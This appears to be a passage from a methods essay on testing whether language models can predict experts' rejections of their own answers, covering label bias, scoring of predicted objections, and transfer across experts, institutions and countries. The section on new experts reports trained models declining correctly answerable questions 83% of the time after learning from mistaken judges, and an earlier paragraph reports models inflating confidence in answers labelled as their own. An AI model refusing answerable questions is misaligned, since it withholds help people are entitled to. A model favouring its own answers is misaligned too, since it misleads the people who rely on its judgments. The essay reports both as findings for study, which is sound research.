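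When the model sees another model's answer, the label saying whose answer it is can distort the comparison. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented the same exam answers to six open models, either as the model's own or as the user's. On average, the models' confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. A test of rejection forecasts should therefore present some identical answers under both labels, so that any change in the forecast can be attributed to the label rather than to self-knowledge.

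Objections to one model's answers may also be easier to foresee than objections to the other's, so both models should forecast the experts' verdicts on both sets of answers. If each model is better than the other at forecasting verdicts on its own answers, self-knowledge is a plausible explanation. If one model is better on both sets, it is probably just the stronger forecaster.

### Scoring the reasons

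A model can predict a rejection for the wrong reason. For example, LLM judges agreed with clinicians that an answer was incomplete but named a different omission. When models correctly detected a fault in a design, Mahmud had two LLM judges classify whether the explanation named the real fault, named a nonexistent one, or was too vague to tell. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation classified as naming a nonexistent fault. Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real fault, but Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, flagged 74% of the faulty designs and correctly explained only 41%.

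When an expert rejects an answer, researchers can compare the model's predicted objection with the one the expert wrote. In the case of the 86-year-old, a prediction that the second drug could make her dizzy and cause another fall would fully match the physician's objection. A prediction that mentions only dizziness would partly match, and one about the drug's cost would not match.

*VeriPhy* (2026), which tests whether AI can find violations of physics in videos, uses the same three grades and lets each predicted flaw match only one real flaw, so a broad objection can't earn credit several times. A model could still name the right objection by listing every possible one, so *VeriPhy* also reports how often the predicted flaws are real. A simpler way to prevent this is to allow the model one main objection per answer.

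In the example of 200 answers, suppose the main objection the model predicted fully matches the expert's in 10 of the 24 rejections it predicted correctly, partly matches in 6 and doesn't match in 8. The model then predicted both the verdict and the full reason for 10 of the 60 rejections, or 17%, compared with a recall of 40% for verdicts alone.

A vague predicted objection, such as "It overlooks the patient's circumstances," can still match an expert's by luck because it would fit many rejected answers. To measure this, researchers can shuffle the predicted objections among the rejected answers and count the matches again. If the shuffled objections match almost as often, the model can predict what experts commonly complain about but not which complaint they will make about a particular answer. Researchers should also compare different experts' reasons for rejecting the same answer, because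 a model cannot be expected to match experts more closely than they match one another.

The grading of matches needs checking too. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) examined an automatic system that matched AI reviewers' concerns with those of human reviewers. Most of its mistakes came from giving full credit when two concerns only partly overlapped. Where this problem did not arise, only 1.3% of the matches were wrong.

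A model's objection may be sound even if no expert raised it. Kim and colleagues asked their scientists whether each criticism was correct, and only then whether it was important and well supported. After giving their own verdicts, experts could judge the model's additional objections in the same order. This would distinguish invented flaws from real ones that the experts had missed or considered trivial.

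### New experts, institutions and countries

A forecaster that predicts one panel's rejections well may have learned only that panel's preferences. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* shows how this can happen with LLM judges. The judges wrongly rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?", and researchers used their verdicts to train Llama models. On new questions of this kind that Llama reliably answered correctly, the trained models declined to answer 83% of the time, compared with 42% for models trained on equally strict but random rejections. Because judges' mistakes can carry over to new questions in this way, a test of a forecaster needs new experts as well as new questions.

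Researchers can add one kind of novelty at a time, keeping the forecaster unchanged.

| What is new | What a fall in the score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Questions only | The forecaster had memorised cases or topics |
| Questions and experts | It had learned individual reviewers' preferences |
| Questions, experts and institution | It had learned local practice |
| Questions, experts, institution and country | It had learned national rules or customs |

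Test results from one institution can be a poor guide to others. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The best agreement with human markers, on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more, was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. On the same measure, GPT-5.4 was the strongest single model at Cambridge and the weakest at Manchester Metropolitan. The study did not test whether models can predict objections to their own answers.

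A forecaster can also rely on different signals for different subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the forecasts tracked the models' real accuracy. On more distant topics, they mostly tracked how strongly a model favoured one option, even when that option was wrong. A model trained to forecast rejection could fail similarly, by predicting that experts will accept every answer it strongly favours.

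A lower score at a new site may also mean that its experts disagree more. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with leading economists on 885 propositions and found that the models did worse where the economists disagreed. Each site therefore needs its own estimate of the noise ceiling. If the AUC and the ceiling fall by a similar amount, the forecaster may be no worse at predicting rejections at the new site.

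If only the calibration gets worse in a new setting, a few verdicts from that setting may be enough to repair it. *Generalized Correctness Models* applied a model that predicts correctness to a new set of questions. After its probabilities were adjusted using 5% of the new data, the model was as well calibrated as one trained on those questions. Such an adjustment would not repair a poor ranking.

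Moving the test to another country can change which answers are correct. A treatment that follows the German guideline may depart from the Ugandan one, and a correct statement of US law may be wrong in Canada. The checkers would have to confirm every answer again under the local standard before the experts there review it. Otherwise the test would count some wrong answers as correct answers that experts rejected.
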